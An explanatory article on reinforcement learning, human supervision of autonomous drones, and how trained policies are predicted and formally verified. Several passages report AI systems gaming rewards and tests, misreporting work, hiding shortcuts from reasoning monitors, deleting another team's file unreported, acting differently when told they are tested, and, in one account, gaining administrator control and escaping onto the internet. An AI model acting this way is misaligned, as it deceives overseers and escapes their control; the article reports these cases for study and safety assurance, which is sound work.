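# Reinforcement learning, human supervision and the growing complexity of autonomous decisions

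## What are reinforcement learning and human-in-the-loop supervision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a score after each one rather than the correct answer, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. This method has produced strong players of board games and video games. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) also lists robots, recommendation systems at Netflix and Spotify, and ChatGPT among the method's uses. Human-in-the-loop supervision gives a person some authority over such a program, either while it learns or once it is in use.

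A small drone crossing busy airspace while a remote pilot watches from the ground is an example of both reinforcement learning and human-in-the-loop supervision. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated this task in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* ("UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft system). Their drone flies at constant speed in a horizontal plane, from a random starting point to a random destination, past other aircraft whose headings shift unpredictably. The software controls only how sharply the drone turns. A flight succeeds if the drone arrives, and fails if it hits another aircraft or runs out of time.

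### The agent and its task

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Here the agent is the drone's navigation software. Everything outside the software is its environment, including other aircraft. By convention, the environment also includes the drone's own motors and sensors, because the software cannot change them at will.

The state is the full set of facts that affect what happens next, here the position, heading and speed of each aircraft. The agent rarely gets the full state and instead receives an observation. In this simulation, the observation contains the distance and bearing of a limited number of nearby aircraft, the age of those measurements, the distance to the edges of the permitted airspace, the distance and bearing of the destination, and the drone's last two turns. Some of this information arrives late, and some is temporarily missing.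 The action is a number between −1 and 1, where −1 is the hardest turn in one direction and 1 is the hardest turn in the other.

After each step, the drone receives a reward, which is also a single number. Conrad and colleagues calculate it by adding several terms. The drone gains points for getting closer to its destination and receives a bonus for arriving. It loses points once the nearest aircraft is inside a set safe distance, and loses more the closer that aircraft gets. It also loses points for abrupt changes of turn, collisions and contact with the boundary, and it loses a small amount at every step. Each term has a weight, and the weights determine the trade-off between delay and safety.

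The return is the sum of the rewards over a flight, and training aims to maximise it rather than any single reward. A detour around a cluster of aircraft slows the drone's progress at every step, but it still brings a higher return than a direct route that ends in a collision. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to turn observations into actions. The value function, or Q-function, is the agent's estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. For the drone, it would give one estimate for "turn left now" and another for "hold course".

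Researchers write the whole task as a Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, T, R, ρ₀, γ)

- S is the set of all possible states, meaning every arrangement of the drone, the traffic and the destination.
- A is the set of actions, here every turn from −1 to 1.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.
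- ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state.
- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

"Markov" refers to the assumption in T that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expected value is an average over all the ways a flight might unfold.

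The assumption holds for states but not for observations, which are all the drone has. An aircraft that vanished from the traffic feed two seconds ago is still in the sky, and a sensible policy has to allow for it. The fuller model, a partially observable Markov decision process, therefore adds the set of possible observations and the probability of receiving each one. Conrad and colleagues give their agent a recurrent neural network as memory, which carries a running summary of past observations from one step to the next.

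During training, the drone flies many simulated missions while the software records its observations, actions and rewards. One network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from the current situation. Another, the actor, holds the policy. The training algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it led to a higher return than the critic estimated, and less likely if the return was lower. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in one update. After enough updates, the actor's parameters encode a way of flying that no engineer wrote out as rules.

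All of this happens in a closed loop. A left turn changes the drone's position and therefore which aircraft come within sensor range, which affects its next turn. After a mistake, the drone has to continue from wherever that mistake left it, whereas a program that sorts photographs can mislabel one picture without affecting the next.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

When a drone goes into service, its developers have to decide what happens to its policy. Retzlaff and colleagues give three options: keep it fixed, let the agent go on learning, or retrain it when the environment changes.

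Safety regulators treat a fixed policy differently from one that keeps learning. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, uses "learned AI" for a system that stays static in operation and "learning AI" for one that keeps changing. A manufacturer can put a learned system through safety checks before the first flight, collect data in service, train a new version and check that version too. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, because it produces new ones as it flies. The checks would have to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA regards as a matter for research. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons similarly send a system back for testing and evaluation after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning, according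 to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Freezing a policy fixes only the numbers in the network. The drone's memory keeps changing throughout the flight, so the same frozen policy can respond differently to the same observation, depending on what came before.

### Where people enter

Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that people are involved in reinforcement learning from the start, since somebody has to define the states, actions and reward before an agent can learn anything. People also decide whether the result is fit to use. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning leaves them out, showing only an agent and an environment.

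Setting the reward is the earliest and perhaps the most powerful form of control, but it is easy to get wrong. Taylor cites a boat that got stuck in a loop because it earned reward there, and did not learn to complete its task.

People can correct the agent while it trains. Taylor notes that a pilot can demonstrate how to fly, while someone with no expertise can still give positive or negative feedback or say which of several flights they prefer. Retzlaff and colleagues add that people can advise the agent on particular actions or forbid some of them. These corrections change the agent's policy, so their effect remains after people stop giving them.

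Once the drone is in service, a person can approve its actions before it takes them. For example, the software might propose a new route through a corridor that helicopters use, then wait for the remote pilot to approve it.

The person can also override actions as they happen. During an override, the supervisor's action goes to the controls in place of the agent's, so Conrad and colleagues distinguish the proposed action, which the policy chose, from the executed action, which the drone carried out. In normal flight the two are identical. During an override the policy continues to propose turns, but the drone follows the supervisor's. The handback is the moment when the agent regains control. An onboard detect-and-avoid system can also act as the supervisor, as can runtime assurance, a simple and well-checked monitor that replaces a more complex controller's action when safety is at stake.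 In the simulation, a short program stands in for a cautious remote pilot and turns away from the nearest aircraft regardless of the destination.

A human is "in the loop" if the system must wait for their approval before acting, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless they override it. The US military applies similar terms to weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. An "in the loop" weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an "on the loop" weapon lets an operator monitor and halt an engagement. An "out of the loop" weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

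In practice, in-the-loop and on-the-loop supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the remote pilot is looking at another screen, an in-the-loop drone keeps to its old route, while an on-the-loop drone takes the new one.

The phrases apply to a decision more than to a whole machine. A "fire and forget" missile counts as in the loop under the US definition because a person identified the target, even though autonomous functions do the rest. Likewise, the drone could need consent to change its route but not to make each turn, since no pilot could approve every turn in time. Machine learning uses "human in the loop" more loosely. As IEEE's *Human In The Loop* explains, the term there typically covers people who label data or review a model's output at any stage, including training. The narrower sense is the useful one for an agent already at work.

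Some operations will have neither arrangement. Draft guidance from June by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) covers both reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

### Prediction, verification and complexity

Predicting an agent means saying what it will do next or over the coming minute, while verifying it means proving that it meets a stated requirement in every case considered, or bounding the probability that it doesn't.

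Being able to predict what a policy will do is different from being able to verify that it meets a requirement, and either is possible without the other. A remote pilot who has watched the drone for months may predict most of its turns and still have no grounds for saying that it will never turn into another aircraft. Conversely, the simulator of Conrad and colleagues holds the drone's position at the boundary whenever it would cross, so every policy meets the requirement "stays inside the permitted airspace". Knowing this doesn't help the pilot predict which way the drone will turn. Verification also covers only the cases checked, so a proof for five nearby aircraft leaves open what happens with six.

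Verification is one part of what the FAA calls safety assurance, meaning all the work done to justify a judgement that the risks are acceptable. Mathematical proof and testing can both contribute to it.

Both prediction and verification get harder as the task grows more complex. Task complexity is separate from the size of the neural network, so a large network that does a narrow job may be easier to check than a small one that drives a car in traffic.

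Part of the complexity comes from the number of situations to cover. Suppose an engineer sorts the position of each nearby aircraft into only ten bands of distance and twelve of direction. One aircraft then has 120 possible positions, five aircraft have about 25 billion combinations (120⁵), and six have about 3 trillion. In practice, distance and direction are continuous, and headings, speeds and missing data add more possibilities.

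There are more cases to cover when a policy's decisions depend on past observations. Conrad and colleagues compare tasks on different timescales. Stabilizing a drone happens over milliseconds, and the controller can rely on the aircraft's current state alone. Avoiding a single nearby aircraft takes seconds and requires only current estimates of the traffic. Navigating a whole mission takes minutes or hours, and the policy may use observations from much earlier. An engineer who wants to cover such a policy has to consider sequences of observations. Even with only ten possible observations at each step, twenty steps would allow 10²⁰ sequences.

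Decisions also become more complex as the number of decision-makers who react to one another grows. If a drone turns left to avoid an air taxi, the air taxi's pilot may see the turn and change course, and the drone then has to respond. Planning the drone's path therefore requires assumptions about how the pilot will behave. Conrad and colleagues expect this problem to become more pressing as air traffic grows denser and more automated, because the behaviour of interacting aircraft becomes harder to model.

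The remote pilot also makes decisions. Conrad and colleagues point out that flight planning cannot remove every conflict. Aircraft stray from their filed plans, surveillance data arrives late, and the operator or remote pilot remains responsible for the safety of the flight. A pilot who sees a collision coming can prevent it, but has to notice the danger in time, choose a manoeuvre that does not create a new one, and return control at a reasonable moment. The drone's policy then resumes from a position it did not steer to, with a memory of turns it did not choose.

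When a pilot supervises the drone, any assessment of its safety has to cover both of them. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The pilot is there as a safeguard against a policy that nobody fully understands, but somebody also has to know how the pilot will behave.

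## Why is a trained policy hard to predict?

The drone's developers can print every parameter in its policy network and follow the arithmetic from any observation to the resulting turn. But the policy is not written as rules such as "give way to aircraft on the right", so engineers usually have to run it to find out how the drone will behave in a new situation.

### A reward sets a goal but not a method

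Designers write the reward, and the system learns its behaviour through training. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour the designers never considered. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an early case that DeepMind researchers documented. A simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball while a person watched. Instead, it learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp to the observer.

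A reward can also favour something that has little to do with its purpose. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on text from the models trained with this reward, which spread the pattern.

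Reward hacking is easiest to measure in agents that write software, because automated tests often score their work. An agent can pass these tests by writing a working program or by exploiting the tests themselves. Anthropic gave its models coding problems that were impossible to solve properly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

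Instructions against cheating do not always reduce it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares several prompts for the same task. The model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Developers can also subtract points for breaking the rules. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training can favour the violation whenever

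G > p × C

where G is the extra reward from the violation, p is the probability that the monitor detects it, and C is the penalty. Suppose a shortcut brings 10 extra points, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches 15% of violations. The expected penalty is 7.5 points, so the shortcut still pays. A monitor that caught more than 20% would make this shortcut a losing bet, but the agent could also learn shortcuts that the monitor misses. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe.

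A faulty reward can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was used for. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The retrained model's behaviour in chats was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved as an agent.

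Some recent models cheat much less than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

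A model that rarely misbehaves in a test may do so more often in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task's prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The author calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, the newer model's behaviour depends partly on whether it has been told that it is in a test.

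### Small errors accumulate

Even with a well-chosen reward, a policy makes some mistakes. Suppose the drone's policy has a 0.1% chance of making a wrong turn at each step, and that errors are independent. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%.

In a closed loop, errors are often not independent. A wrong turn can take the drone to a position that was rare in training, where the next turn is more likely to be wrong too. The chance of at least one error stays at 63%, because it depends only on what happens before the first error, but more errors are likely to follow. With independent errors, a flight of 1,000 steps contains one bad step on average. If every step after the first error were also bad, the average would be about 368.

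Errors can also share a cause. If a sensor fault makes every turn wrong on one flight in a thousand, and the drone otherwise flies perfectly, the error rate per step is still 0.1% averaged over all flights, but only 0.1% of flights contain any error. Someone who knows only the average cannot tell whether to expect a wrong turn on most flights or a complete failure on a few.

Dean Pomerleau encountered the problem of accumulating errors around 1990, when he trained a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van by copying a human driver. The human kept the van in the middle of the lane, so the training data had no examples of returning from the edge. Pomerleau added artificially shifted camera images to teach the network to recover. His network learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning can have the same weakness if its training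 included too few recoveries.

Feedback can also help the drone, since a policy that has learned to steer back on course will correct many small errors. Checking individual decisions does not show whether errors will be corrected or build up. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because its errors compound.

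### The same observation can lead to different actions

The drone's memory can change how it responds to what it currently observes. When the drone observes no aircraft in range and its destination is straight ahead, a good policy makes it fly straight if the sky has been empty for several minutes, but keep its distance from an aircraft that has just dropped out of the traffic feed.

Both actions are sensible, but a remote pilot who has just looked up at the screen cannot tell which to expect. The pilot would need to know what the drone observed earlier and how much of it the network retained. The network stores its summary of the past as a list of numbers, which the pilot cannot read.

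*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) shows how much a policy can depend on such a summary. With its parameters fixed, the policy used its memory to adapt to the particular hand and cube it was controlling. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a simulated run, the hand turned the cube more slowly, then sped up again as the memory refilled.

### Identical training can produce different policies

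Training uses random numbers to set the network's initial parameters, vary the actions the agent tries and generate the situations it encounters. A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random numbers. Two engineers who use the same program and settings but different seeds can end up with different policies.

Small differences grow because the agent learns from the experience its own policy produces. If one drone happens to pass behind another aircraft early in training and earns a good return, it will pass behind aircraft more often and get more practice at it. A second drone might learn to pass in front. The two could reach their destinations equally often and still respond differently to the same aircraft.

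In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on a simulated running robot. They trained it ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the scores in each. The two averages differed so much that they looked like the results of two different algorithms.

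A manufacturer that retrains its drone from scratch cannot assume that the old test results apply to the new policy, even if the training recipe has not changed.

Models from different developers vary even more. Rogero cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, on what OpenAI's o3 model does when human instructions conflict with what the grading program rewards. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewards. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in far more than their seeds, so this result does not refute the original finding, but it does show that predicting one model's behaviour from another's is risky.

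### Strong average play can hide a weakness

The best-known case of a highly capable policy with a serious hidden flaw comes from the game of Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

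In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring, and the loss of so many stones decided the game.

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and it had little practice with threatened rings of this kind because they seldom arose in its ordinary games. They were just as rare in the games that established its strength, so its record did not reveal the problem. Without further training, the adversary's method also worked against other superhuman Go programs. Human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

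Knowing about the flaw did not make it easy to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to its training. A newly trained adversary still won 91% of games.
- The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle several times. The last new adversary won 81%.
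- They also built a Go program around a different type of neural network, and an adversary won 78% of games against it.

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new one, and most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the ring.

These adversaries searched for a weakness over far more games than an ordinary opponent would play. The flaw would rarely matter to someone who practices with KataGo. The traffic a drone ordinarily meets may likewise never expose a weakness in its policy, but someone who wanted to bring the drone down could search for one. Go is also a comparatively easy case, because its rules are exact and both players can see the whole board.

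### A policy that keeps learning can outdate its tests

The flaw in KataGo stayed the same while researchers studied it, but a policy that keeps learning after deployment may lose one flaw and acquire another after its last test. Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) point out in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that some of a learning program's properties come from its data, and nobody knows what its future data will be.

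A learning agent also has to explore, which means choosing an action it does not currently rate as the best, in case that action turns out better than expected. While the agent is exploring, an engineer who knew all of its value estimates might still be unable to predict its next action.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how quickly a learning system can get around a fix. According to Rogero, models in training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the activity caused a crash in early July. The company revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that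 hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

### When the supervisor reads the agent's reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a supervisor seems to have an advantage over the drone's pilot, because the supervisor can read that the agent is about to cheat and stop it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, used a second language model to read the reasoning of o3-mini as it wrote software. Reading the reasoning could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the second model was the weaker one.

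Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

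In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the first run.

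The penalty depended on what the model wrote. The model could avoid it by giving up the shortcut and the reward that came with it, or by still using the shortcut but leaving it out of its reasoning. Training favoured the second option because the model kept the reward.

A supervisor who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen far less talk of shortcuts and concluded that its behaviour was improving. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training, and the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects a real rise to 126, then the number of shortcuts it never mentioned would have grown from about 11 to about 46. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

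Written reasoning can be incomplete without any such accident. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that agents which misreported their work often wrote nothing beforehand about a plan to deceive. A typical line of reasoning was "Let me summarize what I've done." When peralice first read the attempts by Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look at the code showed that it used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

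Checking more thoroughly takes a lot of work. METR first looked for cheating by o3 among runs with unusually high scores. For three families of tasks, its staff then examined every run and found many more attempts, because most failed attempts had not raised the score. METR also used another model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods had a very high rate of false alarms.

### What can be predicted

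One advantage of a frozen policy over a human pilot is that engineers can replay it exactly. Given the same observations, starting memory and random numbers, the drone's software will choose the same turns. After an accident, investigators can rerun the last minute of a flight, change one input at a time and find out which change would have prevented the crash.

Average performance is often easy to forecast as well. If the drone completes 97% of 10,000 simulated flights, its success rate over the next 10,000 will probably be within about half a percentage point of that, provided the traffic and weather are similar. This forecast may be all an operator needs to plan deliveries.

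The forecast depends on counting successes correctly. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how the evaluators counted cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR did not consider any of these values reliable.

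Researchers are also starting to measure how training shapes behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more common in a model. If this approach works at scale, developers could correct the cause of an unwanted trait during training instead of discovering the trait afterwards.

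Large hand-written programs also behave in ways their programmers don't expect. Van Wesel and Goodloe quote an old warning that testing conventional software can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it. Engineers had written that code for the slower Ariane 4, where it worked.

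The Ariane investigators traced the failure to a single operation that programmers could correct. KataGo's developers also knew which positions their program misjudged, but they had no faulty line to rewrite. They could only train it on more examples, and a new adversary still beat the retrained program.

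## How much of a trained policy's behaviour can be verified?

KataGo's ordinary games did not reveal its weakness, because testing covers only the situations tried. Verification checks every situation in a defined set, including those nobody has thought of.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues separates methods that check one decision from methods that follow a policy through many decisions. The single-decision methods are much more mature.

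### Checking a single decision

A single-step problem is to determine whether a policy network f maps any input in a set X to an output in the unsafe set Y.

For the drone, X could contain every observation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and 300 to 320 metres away, with some allowance for sensor noise. Y could contain every output that keeps the drone on its present course. A single counterexample, which is an input in X that leads to an unsafe output, refutes the claim that the policy is safe. To prove the claim, a verifier has to show that X contains no counterexamples.

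A quick way to search for a counterexample is to start with an input in X and repeatedly adjust it to bring the output closer to Y. A failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, because a different starting point might have led to one. A slower but conclusive method is to write the network's arithmetic and the unsafe condition as one set of constraints. Given enough time, a solver either finds an input that satisfies them all or proves that none exists.

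Bound propagation passes the whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. The range within these limits is an over-approximation, usually wider than the true range of outputs. If it does not overlap with Y, the policy is safe for every input in X. If it lies entirely inside Y, every input in X leads to an unsafe output. A partial overlap is inconclusive, since the network may never produce the outputs in the overlapping part.

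A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.15

Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and any y above 0 is unsafe. Then x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.1, and h₂ also lies in this range. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 0.15 puts y between −0.15 and 0.05. The upper limit is above 0, so the result is inconclusive.

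In fact, the network is safe. For y to reach 0.05, both neurons would have to output 0.1 at once, but h₁ does so only when x is 0.6 and h₂ only when x is 0.4. The calculation failed to show this because it treated the two neurons as independent.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at x = 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.5, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is at most 0.1, so y is at most −0.05. Between 0.5 and 0.6, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ is at most 0.1, so y is again at most −0.05. Both halves are safe, so the whole range is safe. If X had run from 0.3 to 0.7, splitting could not have proved it safe, because x = 0.3 gives y = 0.05, which is a genuine counterexample.

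Splitting works here because each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and passes positive values through unchanged. On each side of 0.5, the verifier can determine which neuron outputs zero, and the remaining function is a straight line.

A larger network can have many neurons whose inputs could be either positive or negative, and each one can double the number of cases. Twenty such neurons allow about a million combinations, and forty allow more than a trillion. Verifiers can usually rule out most combinations without checking each one, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network. The problem is NP-hard, so any method that solved it efficiently in every case would also efficiently solve a large family of famously difficult problems.

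Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. A verifier can give each neuron an upper limit that depends on x instead of a fixed one. In the example, h₁ is never more than 0.5(x − 0.4), and h₂ is never more than 0.5(0.6 − x). These limits add up to 0.1 because x cancels out, so y is at most −0.05, which proves safety without a split.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines such linear limits with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

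The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and the largest was an image classifier. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance had five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. A narrow range of inputs leaves few neurons undecided, so a tool may succeed on a large network for inputs near one image but fail on a much smaller network over its full range of inputs.

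### Following a policy over time

A drone can make an acceptable turn at every step and still end up with no safe way out. Multi-step verification therefore checks the positions the drone can reach, which requires a model of the drone's motion and of the surrounding traffic.

A common method starts with a set of possible states and calculates bounds on the actions the policy could take in any of them. The verifier applies those actions to a model of the environment to get a set containing every possible next state, then repeats the process. If none of the sets includes a collision, the policy is safe for that many steps, provided the model is right.

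The sets are over-approximations, and each one is the starting point for the next. If this makes the set 10% wider at every step, after 40 steps it is about 45 times as wide as at the start and may include collisions that could never happen. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces helps, but each piece then needs the whole calculation.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind, with time horizons of 0.4 to 40 seconds. In one, a spacecraft trained by reinforcement learning to dock had to stay within a speed limit for 40 seconds. Its simulated flights looked stable, but one of the tools, CORA, calculated a set that grew so large that the result was inconclusive.

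CORA did better on a simulated quadrotor, proving in 33 seconds that the aircraft would reach its target altitude and stay there within a five-second horizon. It also verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40% of its original width, so the proof covers about 2.6% of the original set of starting states (0.4⁴).

The training method affects how easy a policy is to verify. Two controllers in the competition steered the same simulated robot around an obstacle and had networks of the same size. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of inputs instead of individual points.

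Engineers can sometimes prove that a policy is safe without following it step by step. They look for a function B of the state that is zero or higher in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. They then prove that whenever B is zero or higher, the policy's next action keeps it there. By induction, the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

For a car approaching a wall, B could be the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. Engineers can also use such a function, called a barrier certificate, for runtime assurance, rejecting unsafe actions during operation. For complicated systems, they often have to train a second neural network to act as the certificate, and then verify that network too. The certificate networks in one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks had only two to six inputs.

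### Stating requirements about time

Some requirements are as simple as "never collide", but others involve order or deadlines. Engineers often write these in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

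A version called signal temporal logic adds measurements and time limits. A requirement for the drone might be:

□[0,600] (distance ≥ 150) ∧ ◇[0,600] (arrived)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". The drone must stay at least 150 metres from other aircraft for 600 seconds, and must arrive within that time. This logic also measures how close a flight came to breaking the rule. If the drone's smallest distance from another aircraft was 180 metres, the flight met the distance requirement by 30 metres.

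To check such a requirement, a verifier can turn it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts the system has fulfilled so far. The verifier then examines every combination of the automaton's state and the system's state. Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, which makes formal verification impractical for long tasks or policies with many inputs.

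### Accepting a small probability of error

Verification becomes much cheaper if engineers accept a high probability of safety instead of certainty. Suppose they pick inputs at random from X and the policy chooses a safe action for all of them. If the true share of safe inputs were below R, the chance of getting n safe results in a row would be less than Rⁿ. To be confident at level 1 − δ that at least a share R of the inputs is safe, they need:

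n ≥ ln δ / ln R

With 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001) and a required share of 99.5% (R = 0.995), n is 1,379. It does not depend on the network's size, so the method works just as well for a policy with billions of parameters.

The same formula applies to whole flights. If 1,379 randomly generated flights in a simulator all end safely, engineers can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of flights generated in the same way would be safe. But that allows a failure rate of up to one in 200. Reducing this limit to one in a million would take about 6.9 million flights without a failure.

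Such a probability also depends on how the engineers chose their samples. If they sampled X evenly, 0.5% of the inputs may be unsafe, but the drone could encounter those inputs far more than 0.5% of the time.

### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not whether the failure is an isolated point or part of a large region. Some tools try to find every input in X that leads to an output in Y. Developers could use the results to collect more training data in the dangerous regions, or to keep the system away from them.

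Computing the map exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. It is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"), which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which finding even one may take a very long time.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster method, RF-ProVe. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs, then trains a collection of decision trees that divide the input space into boxes. It keeps boxes in which every sampled input gives the output of interest. If a box contains too few samples to be trusted, RF-ProVe draws more and discards the box if even one gives a different output. Without this last check, the share of wrongly included inputs rose from 0.3% to 3.54% on one task, landing a simulated spacecraft.

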